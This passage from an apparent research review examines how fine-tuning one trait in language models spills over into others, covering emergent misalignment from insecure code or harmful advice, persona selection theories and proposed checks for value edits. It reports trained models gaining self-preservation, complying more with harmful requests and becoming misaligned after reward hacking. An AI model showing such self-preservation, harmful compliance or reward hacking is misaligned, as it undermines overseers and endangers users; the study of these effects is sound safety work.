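On this scale, a rise from 1 to 5 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. Spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's score after training or prompting for A. Calculating spillover for every pair of traits gives a table, called a spillover matrix, for each method and model.

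The average off-target change was typically about a quarter of the intended one (median ratio 0.27), and runs that changed the target trait more also tended to change the others more. The ratio was similar for every method, including system prompts. System prompts don't alter weights, so their spillover can't come from the overlap between keys that causes unrelated facts to change after a weight edit. A shared character could explain the spillover, and so could the answers themselves, since a boastful answer about seizing power will probably also score low on humility. Hunter and colleagues tried to remove test questions that mixed traits, but they say no example answer expresses only one trait.

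Some of the largest side effects came from traits that sound harmless. These are averages for supervised fine-tuning across the three models:

| Trained trait | Unwanted change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | More self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | More compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | More compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
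| Cooperation | More punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | More self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | More spitefulness | +0.56 |

Cooperation training also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users. These traits usually go together in people, so a forecast based on human personality was the opposite. The effect sizes are in standard deviations, so +0.84 doesn't mean that the models complied with 84 percent more requests.

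Much of the spillover was unrelated to the trained trait. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on neutral data, and in Qwen3.5-9B this shifted the scores about half as much as typical spillover did. For each score, they also averaged the changes across all runs that targeted something else, and they call this average drift. Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards claiming sentience, caring less about the user and refusing fewer harmful requests. Its refusal score changed by 0.56 on average, so part of the effect of cooperation training is probably drift.

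The drift was towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. Almost any fine-tuning may partly undo what post-training added. This could also explain why Terry's two groups of sports fans ended up with similar opinions.

The researchers then compared ways of predicting the spillover of supervised fine-tuning:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
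| The same fine-tuning in the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The model's drift | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

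The simple formula with one vector for the assistant predicts that training one trait changes a second as much as training the second changes the first. The last row contradicts this. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. The persona selection model doesn't strictly require equal effects, because a rare trait is stronger evidence about a character than a common one. Still, the correlation between effects in the two directions is only 0.18, which shows little symmetry.

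The results also fit a character with a few broad dimensions better than one with 24 separate dispositions. Three groups of traits accounted for about half of the variation and were similar in all three models. The first combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking. The second contrasted agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness and spite. The third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

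The groups were much harder to find inside the models. In an earlier version of the experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on each trait moved its hidden states, and about half of each movement was in a direction that all the traits shared. After this shared direction was removed, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in the hidden states than random pairs of traits.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and one judge produced all the scores, although a second judge mostly agreed with it. The study also provides less evidence about the traits that matter most for a kind assistant, because supervised fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness, care for users or care for animals in the two post-trained models, and those runs were excluded.

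### Why the training method matters

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from complete. Their main objection is that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait had different side effects. The effects of reinforcement learning were also much more symmetric, with a correlation of 0.56 between effects in opposite directions. If the trait determined which character the language model selected, the training method should matter less.

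The persona selection model appeared eight months before this study, but it suggests a reply. Under that model, everything in the training text is evidence about the character, not just the intended trait. The answers for supervised fine-tuning came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas in reinforcement learning the models wrote their own. Both sets of answers could be cooperative and still suggest different characters. Another of Hunter and colleagues' experiments supports this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from each of three other models, written without aiming at any trait. Its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, clearly in two cases and weakly in the third.

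A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on answers written by a copy that had learned the trait through reinforcement learning. If the side effects resembled those of reinforcement learning, the training text would explain the difference; otherwise, the cause would have to be the training method.

However, the reply makes the theory harder to use, because if any detail of the text can point to a different character, a developer can't predict the side effects from the trait alone. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast spillover using various theories, including the persona selection model. None of the theories clearly improved its forecasts over using its own judgement.

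The reply also can't explain differences between methods that use the same text. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time after low-rank adaptation and 0.3 percent of the time after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning also caused broad misalignment.

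Drake and Eberstadt explain the adoption of a malicious character as a shortcut. With a small update, the model can't easily learn exactly when to write insecure code, so its whole character becomes worse, while a larger update lets it learn the narrow behaviour directly. This is compatible with Marks and colleagues' argument that training reuses characters because they are a simple way to fit the data. But it means the same examples can change a whole character or a single habit, depending on how much of the model an editor allows to change.

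Blocking the character doesn't always work either. Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the misaligned direction while training it on the bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19 to about 28 percent, while steering along random directions didn't increase it.

The Assistant may also become less like a character from pretraining as the amount of reinforcement learning increases. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a character selected earlier may not remain stable during this training. *RL creates split personas* discusses whether a model might learn different personas for different settings, so that no single character has the values an editor wants to change. Marks and colleagues say that scaling up post-training could make their account less useful, although they had not seen this happen during 2025.

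### Stated preferences and implanted facts

Editors could also try to change a model's values indirectly, by changing the factual beliefs that support them. For example, a model that believed factory farming causes terrible suffering might recommend eating less meat. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) compares this approach with training on preferences.

For the preferences, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect weakened as the questions moved further from the training topics, but it still influenced the models' behaviour on a separate task measuring gender bias. For the facts, they used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly, but not their answers to loosely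 related questions or their behaviour on other tasks.

The two kinds of training differed in topic and format, as well as in whether they taught a preference or a fact. One used conversations and the other used documents, and this difference could matter a great deal. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written documents with harmful content did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but that synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. A conversation shows what the assistant itself says, whereas a document may show only what someone else wrote.

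Documents can change behaviour when they are about the assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The documents about factory farming made claims about the world, so they may not have changed how the model represents the assistant. This would also fit Jose and Stastny's result, in which a model that learned to reward hack became misaligned despite training on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable.

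A better comparison would use one topic and one format, and vary only whose view the text describes. One set of documents would say that factory farming is cruel, another that many people think so, and a third that the assistant thinks so. If values are attributes of a character the model represents, the third set should change the assistant's behaviour most.

### Whether values are bound to the assistant

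None of these experiments shows that a model binds a value to the assistant the way it binds a country to a person. Feng and Steinhardt could make the model exchange its answers about people's countries by swapping the tags. A similar test for values would put the assistant and a character with opposite values in one prompt, swap their tags, and check whether each then made the other's choices. There is some reason to expect this to work, since Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model represents traits in the assistant's self-description the same way as those in any other character's. But they studied traits stated in a prompt, not values from post-training, which are in the weights.

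One observation suggests that such values aren't strictly bound to the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's task, either a harmless probability problem (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many such prompts, the base model gave both results about equal probability.

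The assistant's preferences affected text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the assistant's traits leak into other characters. If they do, editing the assistant's traits could also change other characters, as if changing Liv's citizenship to Japanese had also changed her brother's.

The directions in Nadaf's experiment came from descriptions of the person speaking, but they may represent recklessness in general. As a result, the experiment has a similar gap: it doesn't show whether the model could keep a reckless speaker apart from a cautious one in the same conversation. Harmful training may even weaken that ability. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training makes a model's characters less distinct from each other, as well as selecting a darker one.

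### Checks for an edit of values

As with facts, a right answer to the question used in training reveals very little about what the edit changed. An editor would need several other tests:

| Check | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Describe the situation in new words | The edit works only for one phrasing |
| Give tasks that never mention the value | The model's stated opinion has changed, but its behaviour hasn't |
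| Measure many other traits, including refusals and self-preservation | The edit has harmful side effects |
| Train a copy on the same amount of neutral data | Drift accounts for part of the change |
| Ask the model to write characters with other values | The change has spread beyond the assistant |
| Repeat the tests after further training | Later training undoes the edit |

The third check needs to measure more than average spillover, because an edit could leave most traits almost unchanged and still make the model much more likely to help with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues therefore recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, even when its aim is benign.

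Inspecting the training data can't replace these tests, because the preferences that led a model to identify as Hitler would have passed a careful safety audit. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) also found that training on ordinary material such as workplace policies shifted models' political views on unrelated subjects. Putting a few of the training examples in a prompt showed the direction of the shift in advance. This check is easy to run, but fine-tuning pushed the models to greater extremes than prompting did, including endorsing political violence.

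Asking the edited model about itself isn't reliable either. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that models trained on different kinds of harmful data developed different personas, and that the reliability of their self-descriptions depended on the data.

The last check matters because character changes can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues realigned an emergently misaligned model with only a few hundred benign examples. This is encouraging for repairs, but a beneficial edit might be just as easy to undo. Removing a trait permanently may be harder. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the persona directions out of the weights after harmful training, but all three left the misaligned disposition in place. In the clearest case, about 97 percent of the pattern re-formed in the part of the hidden state that the edit had cleared.
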